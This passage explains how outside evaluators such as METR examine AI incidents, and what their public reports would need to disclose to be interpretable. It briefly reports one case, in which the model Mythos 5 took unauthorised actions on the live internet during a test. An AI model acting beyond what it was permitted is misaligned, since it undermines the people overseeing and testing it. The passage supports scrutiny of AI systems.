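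**Outside evaluators** can examine evidence that a customer never sees. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. An outside group can also find problems by running its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

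The shop benefits from such access only through what the evaluators can publish. METR may have to leave some of what it learns in confidence out of a public report, and an investigation of past security tests won't show how a model handles refunds. A useful report would state which questions the evaluators could investigate, what material they saw, and whether the developer could remove passages or delay publication. Otherwise, if the report doesn't mention a problem, a reader can't tell whether the evaluators looked and found nothing, never had the chance to look, or found something they couldn't publish.
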